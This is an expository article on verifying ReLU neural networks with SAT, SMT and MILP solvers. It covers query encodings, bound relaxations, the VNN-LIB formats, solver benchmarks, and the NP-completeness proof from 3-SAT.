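# Verifying neural networks with SMT and SAT solvers, and meta-solvers that combine them

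## What a verification query asks, and what SAT and SMT solvers do

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to prove properties of hardware and software. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs the network might receive, and a description of outputs it must never produce. It either proves that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output, or returns an input that does. Testing can find such an input but cannot prove that none exists. Earlier certification work for one aircraft collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) consider such testing insufficient for a neural-network version of the system, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between any two test points.

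Many verifiers rely on SAT (satisfiability) or SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, programs that decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. Engineers used these solvers on chips and software long before anyone tried them on neural networks, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that older work.

### The query

A feed-forward network is a function from one list of numbers to another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in an image. It passes through a series of layers, and each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. In the networks that matter here this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z): a positive z goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. If x₀ is the input, layer i computes

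xᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights and the vector bᵢ the added constants. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU, and its values are the network's outputs. For a classifier there is one score per class. Verification starts after training, so all the weights are known constants and only the input is free to vary.

A verification query consists of a network N, a set of allowed inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. It asks whether any allowed input x produces a forbidden output N(x). In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) put the question the other way round, asking whether the output condition Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies the input condition Φ.

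For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. If a network correctly labels an image as the digit 7, the allowed inputs are all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than δ. An output is forbidden if another digit's score is at least as high as the score for 7. Each query tests one value of δ, so finding how far the robustness extends requires repeating the query with different values. Katz and colleagues did this on a collision-avoidance network. At one of their five test points, they found a label-changing input for δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none for δ = 0.025, so the limit lies between those values.

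The second standard example comes from that collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on when to turn. Its designers had a lookup table of more than two gigabytes and explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs (the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's relative heading, and the two speeds) and scores five possible advisories. The lowest score wins. One property concerns an intruder almost dead ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

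| Input | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Angle to intruder | within 0.06 radians of straight ahead |
| Intruder's relative heading | at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite) |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

At those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second apart horizontally. The network must not advise "clear of conflict", so an output is forbidden if that advisory has the lowest of the five scores.

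Both queries describe the failure, not the desired behaviour, because a solver looks for a single assignment of values that makes its constraints true, whereas the desired property is a claim about every one of infinitely many inputs. The query therefore states the negation of the property. "Every allowed input gives an acceptable output" is true exactly when "some allowed input gives a forbidden output" is false. If the solver answers "satisfiable", the assignment it returns contains a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. If it answers "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the property holds. The field's yearly competition follows the same convention, according to the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

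### SAT, linear programming and SMT

A SAT solver works on variables that are either true or false. Its input is normally a set of clauses, each a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true, such as "a, or not b, or c". The solver sets variables one at a time and works out what follows. If a is false and b is true, that clause forces c to be true. When nothing more follows, the solver guesses another variable's value and continues. If a clause becomes false, it goes back and changes a guess. It stops when every clause is true, or when a clause is false and there is no guess left to change. The number of combinations to try can grow exponentially with the number of variables, but good solvers avoid most of them. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) reports that solvers could by then decide industrial problems with tens of thousands of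 variables and millions of clauses.

A linear program (LP) is a list of linear equations and inequalities over real-valued variables, such as x + y ≤ −1, that must all hold at once. An LP often also has a quantity to maximise or minimise, but a yes-or-no query only requires finding a point that satisfies the list or showing that none exists. The classic algorithm, the simplex method, is fast in practice and can solve even very large LPs easily. However, an LP cannot express "or", so it cannot state that at least one of two constraints must hold.

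An SMT solver accepts formulas with both ingredients. Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, gives a small example with four constraints:

(x ≥ 0 or 2x + y ≥ 1) and y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1

The SMT solver first replaces each inequality with a true/false variable, naming them a, b, c and d in order. This gives "(a or b) and c and d", which a SAT solver can handle without doing any arithmetic. The SAT solver might return an assignment where a, c and d are true and b is false. A second program, the theory solver (here an LP solver), then checks the arithmetic. It finds that x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1 cannot all hold, since two non-negative numbers cannot have a negative sum. The SMT solver therefore adds a conflict clause, "not a, or not c, or not d", which permanently rules out this combination.

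When the SAT solver runs again, c and d must still be true, so the new clause forces a to be false, and b must then be true. The theory solver now checks 2x + y ≥ 1, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1. Doubling the last inequality gives 2x + 2y ≤ −2. Because y is not negative, 2x + y is also at most −2, which contradicts 2x + y ≥ 1. A second conflict clause rules out b, c and d all being true. No true/false assignment remains, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and two arithmetic checks were enough to show this for all real numbers x and y.

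This division of labour is called DPLL(T). The T stands for the theory, in this case linear arithmetic, and DPLL for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose search procedure dates from the early 1960s. The name is a little out of date because the SAT solvers inside now use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a later method that learns clauses from dead ends in the search, as Kroening and Strichman remark in *From Propositional to Quantifier-Free Theories*. Unlike the worked example, real implementations usually check partial assignments with the theory solver, so that an arithmetical contradiction can cut off a branch early. The theory solver may also report that the constraints so far already settle some other inequality.

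This design is attractive because it is modular. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2021) describes the common practice of writing a theory solver only for constraints joined by "and", and leaving every "or" to the SAT solver. Neural networks fit this arrangement well because a ReLU is an "or" between two linear pieces.

### Phases and the number of cases

A ReLU neuron with weighted input z has output y = max(0, z), which means that either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. The neuron is active in the first case and inactive in the second, and this state is called its phase. Fixing the phase removes the "or" and leaves only linear constraints, so fixing the phase of every ReLU makes all the network's constraints linear. If the input set and the forbidden outputs are also described by linear inequalities joined by "and", the query is then a single linear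 program.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons, which Katz and colleagues use as an illustration, is small enough to do by hand. The hidden neurons receive x and −x, and the output y is the sum of their two ReLUs, so y is the absolute value of x. Let the allowed inputs be −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and let any output of 1.5 or more be forbidden. There are four combinations of phases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | What the phases require | Output | Can y reach 1.5? |
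|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = 0 | y = 0 | no |
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 | y = x, at most 1 | no |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 | y = −x, at most 1 | no |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | y = 0 | no |

Each row is a linear program without a solution. The rows cover every input, so the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the property.

If n neurons could each be in either phase, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to list. But many neurons have only one possible phase for the allowed inputs. Suppose the small example had allowed only 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1. The first neuron would then receive at least 0.2 and always be active, the second would receive at most −0.2 and always be inactive, and one linear program would be enough. A neuron is stable if the verifier's computed bounds on z leave it only one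 phase, and unstable if they allow both. Only unstable neurons can force a split into cases. A smaller input set generally leaves fewer unstable neurons. Tighter bounds can also reduce their number, since loose bounds may allow both phases even when the allowed inputs produce only one.

Splitting on one neuron can also fix others, because the added constraint tightens bounds elsewhere in the network. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, all the rest were fixed. They proved the head-on property above for all 42 networks they tested, using 52,080 splits in total, or 1,240 per network on average. The worst-case figure of 2ⁿ is therefore a poor estimate of the work a particular query will need.

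### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it decides every query given enough time. Solving one linear program for each combination of phases is sound and complete but too slow for most networks, so many methods give up completeness for speed.

They do this by reasoning about a looser version of the network, one that allows every output the real network can produce and some that it cannot. In the small example, a crude method might bound each hidden neuron's output between 0 and 1 and conclude that y lies between 0 and 2. That is enough to prove that y never exceeds 2, but not to rule out 1.5, because the method does not account for the fact that the two neurons cannot both output 1. Zhang and colleagues call this a false alarm, because the looser version violates the property although the network does not. A sound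 but incomplete verifier then has to answer "unknown", while a complete one can split on a phase and try again.

A complete algorithm always reaches an answer if given enough time, but that time may exceed the user's limit. Katz and colleagues proved that their algorithm is complete, yet it timed out on 4 of the 45 networks when checking the first property in their list. They also proved that it is sound, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point numbers for speed, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee a sound result.

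### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one network, one input set and one property. If further training changes the weights, the proof no longer applies. A robustness proof for one photograph does not cover the next photograph, or a rotation of the first that changes some pixel values by more than δ. It shows that the label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, but not that the label is right.

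The property may also cover less than what people care about. The ACAS Xu proof establishes that certain networks do not advise "clear of conflict" in a certain kind of encounter. Whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other depends on how they move over time, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. Sometimes the property is wrong. Another item on their list required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

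Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. An output very close to the boundary of the forbidden region can therefore fall inside it in one arithmetic and outside it in the other.

### A short history

SMT has roots in the late 1970s, and its modern solvers grew out of the SAT advances of the 1990s. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a solver named HySAT to check a network with three hidden neurons that predicted the position of a robot arm. The neurons applied a smooth S-shaped function, which Pulina and Tacchella enclosed in boxes so that the solver could work with linear constraints. They had hoped to keep the prediction within 0.35 metres of the centre. The solver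 found inputs that took it beyond 0.55 metres and proved that none took it beyond 0.575. To their knowledge nobody had formally verified a learned function of this kind before, and the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats their paper as the field's starting point. Their follow-up work of 2012 reached only about 20 hidden neurons. In 2017 Reluplex, a linear-programming solver extended to ReLUs, raised that to 300, the size of the ACAS Xu networks. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, Marabou, which still has a DPLL(T)-style procedure at its core. Researchers have compared their verifiers in a competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, and the competition's query format began as a subset of the standard language for SMT solvers.

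## Writing a ReLU network as constraints for a general-purpose solver

To verify a network with a general-purpose SMT solver, a translator must first write the network, the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs as a single formula. This translation is mechanical and works for any ReLU network. But two correct translations of the same network can take very different times to solve, mostly because they differ in how tightly they bound each neuron's value.

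### From network to formula

The translator creates a real-valued variable for each input and two for each hidden neuron, z for its weighted input and a for its output. It can also keep one variable per neuron by substituting the weighted sum wherever z appears. Each layer becomes a list of linear equations, such as z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. The convolutional layers of image networks need nothing extra, because they also compute weighted sums, with many neurons sharing the same weights. The limits on the inputs and the conditions defining forbidden outputs are usually linear inequalities already.

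Only the ReLU needs an "or":

(z ≤ 0 and a = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and a = z)

SMT languages also have an if-then-else operator, which gives the shorter form "a = (if z ≥ 0 then z else 0)". *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) instead uses a true/false variable δ for the phase. If δ is true, then z ≥ 0 and a = z; if it is false, then z ≤ 0 and a = 0. All three forms allow the same values of z and a. Max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of several values, can be encoded the same way because max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q).

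A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show the whole process. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

An output is forbidden if y ≥ 2.5. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, the query looks like this, with one ReLU written as a disjunction and the other as an if-then-else ("ite"):

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
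(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const z1 Real)
(declare-const z2 Real)
(declare-const a1 Real)
(declare-const a2 Real)
(declare-const y Real)

; allowed inputs
(assert (and (<= (- 1.0) x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= (- 1.0) x2) (<= x2 1.0)))

; the network
(assert (= z1 (+ x1 x2)))
(assert (= z2 (- x1 x2)))
(assert (or (and (<= z1 0.0) (= a1 0.0))
            (and (>= z1 0.0) (= a1 z1))))
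(assert (= a2 (ite (>= z2 0.0) z2 0.0)))
(assert (= y (+ a1 a2)))

; forbidden outputs
(assert (>= y 2.5))
(check-sat)
```

Operators come before their arguments, and QF_LRA stands for quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. The correct answer is "unsat" because y never exceeds 2. If both ReLUs are active, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, y equals z₁ or z₂, which is also at most 2. If neither is active, y = 0. Replacing 2.5 with 2 would change the answer to "sat", with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample.

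A DPLL(T) solver has to find this out by choosing phases and checking the arithmetic. Suppose it starts by making the first ReLU inactive, so that a₁ = 0. The second ReLU is still undecided, and until the solver picks one side of its "or", no linear constraint limits a₂. The theory solver can therefore set a₂ to 2.5 without contradiction, and it finds a contradiction only once both phases are fixed. In a large network, the solver may have to guess many phases before it can rule out any combination of them. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, attributes the poor performance of SMT solvers on such formulas to the number of phase combinations they have to go through.

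### One 0/1 variable per ReLU

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has no "or", but a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1 does the same job. The translator first needs numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every allowed input. If l is negative and u positive, so that the ReLU is unstable, four inequalities describe it exactly:

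- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·δ
- a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

With δ = 0, the third inequality becomes a ≤ 0. Together with the first, this gives a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The fourth becomes a ≤ z − l, which already holds because a = 0 and z ≥ l. With δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes a ≤ z. Together with the second, this gives a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. The third becomes a ≤ u, which already holds because u is an upper bound on a. Each value of δ therefore enforces one phase and makes the other phase's upper bound on a redundant. Modellers call this a "big-M" encoding, after the large constant M traditionally used to make constraints redundant, which u and −l replace here.

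A stable ReLU needs no δ. If l ≥ 0, the translator writes a = z, and if u ≤ 0, it writes a = 0.

Gokavarapu proves that the four inequalities are exact and that the SMT and MILP versions of a query always have the same answer, provided the bounds are valid. For example, if z could reach 3 but the translator used u = 2, the formula would leave out some possible inputs, and a solver could "prove" a false property.

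Valid but very loose bounds can also cause numerical errors. MILP solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic and accept a δ that is only very nearly a whole number. With u = 10,000, a δ of 0.00001 would let a supposedly inactive neuron output 0.1. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) report in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that some of their MILP encodings returned counterexamples that were invalid when checked, and they traced these to the large constants. The errors disappeared in a version that minimised an output measuring how far the property holds and stopped only when it found a negative value, instead of accepting any solution at exactly zero.

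### Why the bounds decide the cost

A MILP solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the query is unsatisfiable and the solver can stop. Otherwise the solver picks a δ with a fractional value, tries 0 and 1 separately, and repeats. The solving time therefore depends on how close the relaxed problem is to the original, which depends on l and u.

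A short calculation shows how. As δ grows, the limit u·δ rises and the limit z − l·(1 − δ) falls, since l is negative. The value of δ that leaves a the most room is the one where the two are equal, δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Putting this into either limit gives

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This inequality, together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, confines the point (z, a) to a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's graph is the two lower sides, and the triangle's other points are ones the ReLU cannot produce. Ehlers introduced this triangle relaxation to neural network verification, and Bunel and colleagues showed that the big-M encoding reduces to it when δ may be fractional. No set of linear inequalities can be tighter for a single ReLU when only l and u are known. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter, and it is zero when either bound is zero.

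In the two-neuron example, the simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which adds the smallest possible values of the terms to get a lower bound and the largest to get an upper bound. Both z₁ and z₂ then lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4, which does not rule out 2.5.

The triangle does better. With l = −2 and u = 2 it gives a₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and a₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1. Adding them,

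y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

because x₂ cancels out. The relaxed problem does reach 3, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, by giving each ReLU an output of 1.5 when the real output is 1. So the triangle relaxation doesn't prove the property either, and the solver has to split:

| Phases fixed so far | Largest y in the relaxed problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | split on the first ReLU |
| first inactive | 2 | discard |
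| first active | 3 | split on the second ReLU |
| both active | 2 | discard |
| first active, second inactive | 2 | discard |

This takes five linear programs, one more than trying all four combinations, so the relaxation saves nothing on a network this small. But the solver discarded the "first inactive" branch without deciding the second ReLU, which the plain SMT encoding could not do. If 30 ReLUs had still been undecided there, discarding the branch would have avoided up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion.

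Loose bounds would remove this advantage. Setting l = −100 and u = 100 for both neurons is valid and keeps the encoding exact, but the first relaxed problem would then allow y to reach 101.

It is also possible to improve the bounds before splitting. Ehlers does so by adding the forbidden-output condition to the relaxed problem, then minimising and maximising each neuron's value under all the constraints together. The new bounds need only hold for counterexamples, which are all the solver is looking for. In the example, any counterexample must satisfy both y ≥ 2.5 and y ≤ x₁ + 2, so x₁ is at least 0.5. Since x₂ lies between −1 and 1, z₁ and z₂ must then both be at least −0.5. Redrawing the triangles with l = −0.5 gives a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4 for each ReLU, and

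y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so there is no counterexample. One round of tightening has proved the property without fixing a single phase.

Tightening bounds by linear programming takes two optimisations per neuron, and these get slower as the network grows. Bunel and colleagues found it worthwhile on the ACAS Xu networks, where a MILP encoding with interval bounds was much slower than the same encoding with bounds from the triangle relaxation. Even using the larger of −l and u on both sides, as some earlier encodings did, made solving slower. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), the extended version of that study, calls the linear-programming approach computationally infeasible for networks with large convolutional layers and uses looser bounds that are faster to compute for them.

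### Properties with "and" and "or"

An SMT solver can take any combination of "and", "or" and "not" in the property. Many specialised verifiers accept only a box of inputs and a list of output inequalities that must all hold. Shriver and co-authors, who built the DNNV framework for running different verifiers on the same query, proved that a translator can always bridge this gap. Scott, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Goose*, restate the result and use it in their meta-solver, which also translates networks for the MILP solvers SCIP and Gurobi and the SMT solvers cvc5 and Z3. Any property built from linear constraints on inputs and outputs reduces to a list of subqueries of the form

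x lies in a box, y lies in a box, and Ay ≤ b

where A is a matrix and b a vector, so that each row of Ay ≤ b is one linear inequality on the outputs. The original query has a counterexample if at least one subquery has a solution.

To produce the list, the translator negates the property and moves each "not" inwards until it applies to a single inequality, so "not (p and q)" becomes "(not p) or (not q)". It then multiplies out the brackets, turning "(p or q) and r" into "(p and r) or (q and r)", until the whole formula is a list of alternatives. Local robustness of a digit classifier produces only nine subqueries, because the correct digit must score higher than each of the other nine and the property can fail for any one of them.

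Multiplying out can also produce exponentially many subqueries. Suppose a network reads 20 sensors, and each reading may lie in either of two separate ranges. The description needs only 40 ranges, but the allowed inputs form 2²⁰ boxes, more than a million, and each box is a subquery. Scott and colleagues acknowledge this worst case but say it rarely occurs in practice.

Bunel and colleagues need one query instead of many because they build the property into the network. They add layers that compute how far each inequality is from being violated, then combine the results with max-pooling, since at least one of these numbers is positive exactly when their maximum is positive. The network then has a single output, which is negative only for a counterexample. However, the added layers contain non-linear units, and the solver may have to split on these too.

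### VNN-LIB

The SMT-LIB text above contains both the network and the property. For a network with millions of weights, this text would be unwieldy, and the solver would check a rewritten copy of the network rather than the file that runs in the product. Verifiers therefore usually read the network from one file in ONNX, a common exchange format for machine-learning models, and the property from another in VNN-LIB.

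VNN-LIB 1.0 uses a small part of SMT-LIB. A query consists of assertions like those in the example, and by convention variables starting with X are inputs and those starting with Y are outputs. This made the format easy to read, but nobody had written down exactly what counted as a valid query. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools ended up accepting incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also assumed one network with one input array and one output array, and it had no way to specify whether numbers were exact reals or floating-point.

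Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and a type system, and each query declares its networks explicitly. After a line giving the version, the example becomes:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y[0] 2.5))
```

The type "real" explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the deployed network will round. An author who wants the solver to account for rounding uses a type such as float32 instead.

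A query can now declare several networks, or the same one twice. For example, checking that a loan model never lowers an applicant's score when income rises requires comparing its outputs on two different inputs. In version 1.0, users had to merge two copies of the model into one ONNX file, with nothing to indicate to the solver that the copies were identical. In version 2.0, users can declare the second network equal to the first, which lets the solver reuse bounds. They can also declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Queries can also constrain values inside a network, as well as its inputs and outputs.

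The version 2.0 grammar allows a query to multiply two variables, and the linear encodings described here don't cover such a term. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the additions in version 2.0, but Roy and colleagues write that it has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0.

The new version caught on quickly. Every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a 2.0 version, and the tools could read most of them. They used the 1.0 version when a 2.0 file contained a construct they didn't support.

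### How well direct translation worked

In Pulina and Tacchella's early work on smooth activation functions, narrower boxes around the curve gave the solver more cases to check. Tacchella (2011) tested the leading SMT solvers on such encodings in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* and found the encodings too hard for them. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) ran a larger evaluation and described neural networks as an outstanding challenge for SMT solvers. In 2015, a different group extended an SMT solver for non-linear arithmetic, but according to Ehlers it already had difficulty with 26 nodes.

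ReLUs removed the need for boxes, but the number of phase combinations remained a problem. Ehlers designed the verifier Planet to address it. A SAT solver chooses the phases, and before each new guess a linear-programming solver checks whether the triangle relaxation still has a solution. After each guess, Planet also propagates bounds through the network to find other phases that the guess determines.

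Ehlers tested Planet on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The network has six inputs, a max-pooling layer and 21 ReLUs. For 100 example situations, he used binary search to look for the largest change to the inputs that could not alter the prediction, which produced 500 queries. He compared Planet with Gurobi and with Yices, an SMT solver, because these two had done best among the general-purpose solvers in Katz and colleagues' tests.

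Gurobi and Yices were both too slow for practical use on the plain encodings. Ehlers then gave them the linear constraints that Planet had computed, including the triangle constraints. Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries, and Yices improved but remained slower. This suggests that much of Planet's advantage came from the extra constraints, which any solver could use, rather than from its search. The comparison is a little unfair to Yices, which calculates with exact fractions while Gurobi and Planet round.

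He also tried a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, including the input pixels, and about 95% accuracy. One test asked for an image that the network would classify as a 2 by at least a given margin over every other digit:

| Required margin | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | image found | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | image found | 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | no answer | stopped after 4 hours |
| 50 | proved that no such image exists | 4 min 41 s |

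The hard queries are those near the boundary between satisfiable and unsatisfiable. Far from that boundary, either a counterexample is easy to find or a loose relaxation is enough to prove that none exists. In networks that Bunel and colleagues trained to vary one factor at a time, properties that held or failed by a wide margin were easy for all their solvers, while those that held or failed narrowly were hard for all of them.

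Bunel and colleagues' main experiment was the first to compare SMT-based tools, MILP and branch and bound on the same queries. Branch and bound splits a problem into parts, computes a bound for each and discards the parts that cannot contain a counterexample. The researchers pointed out that Planet and Reluplex already work this way and differ mainly in how they split the problem and compute bounds, which suggested other combinations. The best of these, BaBSB, splits the range of an input instead of the phase of a ReLU, and recomputes the bounds of every neuron after each split.

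Each solver had two hours per query on a single processor core. On Ehlers's 500 collision queries, most solvers finished everything within about ten seconds. Their results differed more on the 188 ACAS Xu queries. Reluplex, the best of the existing approaches, solved 79% in two hours, ahead of Planet and the big-M encoding in Gurobi. BaBSB solved 98% within one hour and took about a hundredth of Reluplex's time to reach 79%.

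On a sample of 20 queries, BaBSB took 1.8 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 for Reluplex, 0.017 for Gurobi and 0.0015 for Planet. It still performed best because its tighter bounds meant that it needed far fewer subproblems. Another variant splits on ReLU phases and uses the triangle relaxation, as Planet does, but recomputes the bounds after every split. It also solved many more queries than Planet. Some of the gap may be due to the linear-programming software, though. According to the extended study, Planet and Reluplex used a free library, while the new methods used Gurobi, which is potentially faster.

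That study also tested larger digit classifiers, and the ranking changed. On queries that the big-M encoding could solve within 100 seconds, Planet, Reluplex and the ReLU-splitting variant timed out every time, and BaBSB did poorly because an image has too many inputs to split. A method with loose bounds that are quick to compute and a better rule for choosing which ReLU to split did best overall. It beat the big-M encoding throughout on a network with 4,804 ReLUs, but fell slightly behind on the hardest queries for a smaller version with 1,226. On a set of small networks whose neurons were strongly correlated, the big-M encoding beat every other method.

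Newer tools still use direct translation. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, relies mainly on fast bound computations on graphics processors, but for smaller networks it passes a MILP encoding with tightened bounds to a general-purpose solver.

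## Why the problem is hard: logic puzzles inside ReLU networks

Better bounds reduce the number of phase combinations a solver has to try, but every method described so far still has to try exponentially many on some networks. This is probably true of any method, because Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that ReLU verification is NP-complete, like many famous puzzles and scheduling problems.

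NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for all of them. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open, though most computer scientists expect that none does.

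### Checking a guess

The certificate for a verification query gives a phase for each ReLU and, if the property lists several kinds of forbidden output, specifies which kind to look for. Fixing these choices turns the query into a single linear program, which known algorithms can solve in polynomial time. (The simplex method does not always run in polynomial time, though its bad cases are contrived.) The query is satisfiable exactly when some certificate gives a linear program with a solution, so the problem is in NP.

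Nobody knows of an equally short certificate for "unsatisfiable". A single guess can find a counterexample, but ruling out every counterexample may require checking a huge number of cases. Deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

The usual verification questions are hard only because of the ReLUs. Without them, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that each of these questions is then a linear program. But questions about changes to the weights are at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, even in a network without ReLUs.

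### Building 3-SAT from ReLUs

The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a network. The problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation.

Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The literal "x" then has the value x, and "not x" has the value 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have the values l₁, l₂ and l₃, compute

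1 − ReLU(1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃)

If all three literals are false, the ReLU receives 1 and the result is 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU receives 0 or less and the result is 1. To combine the clauses, let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of all the clause ReLUs, so that y₁ equals 1 only if every clause is true.

There is a loophole, because the inputs are real numbers. With every input at ½, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so y₁ = 1 even for an unsatisfiable formula. A second construction closes it:

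x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This term equals x when x ≤ ½ and 1 − x when x ≥ ½, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at 0 and 1. The output y₂ is the sum of these terms over all variables. The query requires an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and it is satisfiable exactly when the formula is.

Take the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)". The two clause neurons compute ReLU(1 − a − b − c) and ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which gives:

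| a, b, c | First clause neuron | Second clause neuron | y₁ | y₂ | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no, the first clause is false |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no, the second clause is false |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | no, the inputs are fractions |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The last row is both a counterexample to the network's property and a solution of the formula. The network needs eight ReLUs, one for each clause and two for each variable, since x also has to pass through the hidden layer as ReLU(x). The number of ReLUs grows in proportion to the size of the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also be used to solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

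Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) that the problem stays hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, for any input region that contains an open set. According to them, the proof by Katz and colleagues needed more outputs than inputs.

### How the puzzle defeats a relaxation

These networks are also a worst case for the triangle relaxation. The neuron computing ReLU(2x − 1) receives values between −1 and 1, so the triangle lets its output be as high as x. The term x − ReLU(2x − 1) can then be 0 for any x, so the constraint meant to exclude fractions has no effect. Setting every input to ½ therefore solves the relaxed problem for every 3-SAT formula, even unsatisfiable ones.

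Tightening the bounds by linear programming, as Ehlers did, doesn't help. If each clause has three different variables, any one variable can move to 0 or 1 while the others stay at ½, and the literals in every clause still add up to at least 1, so no variable's range shrinks.

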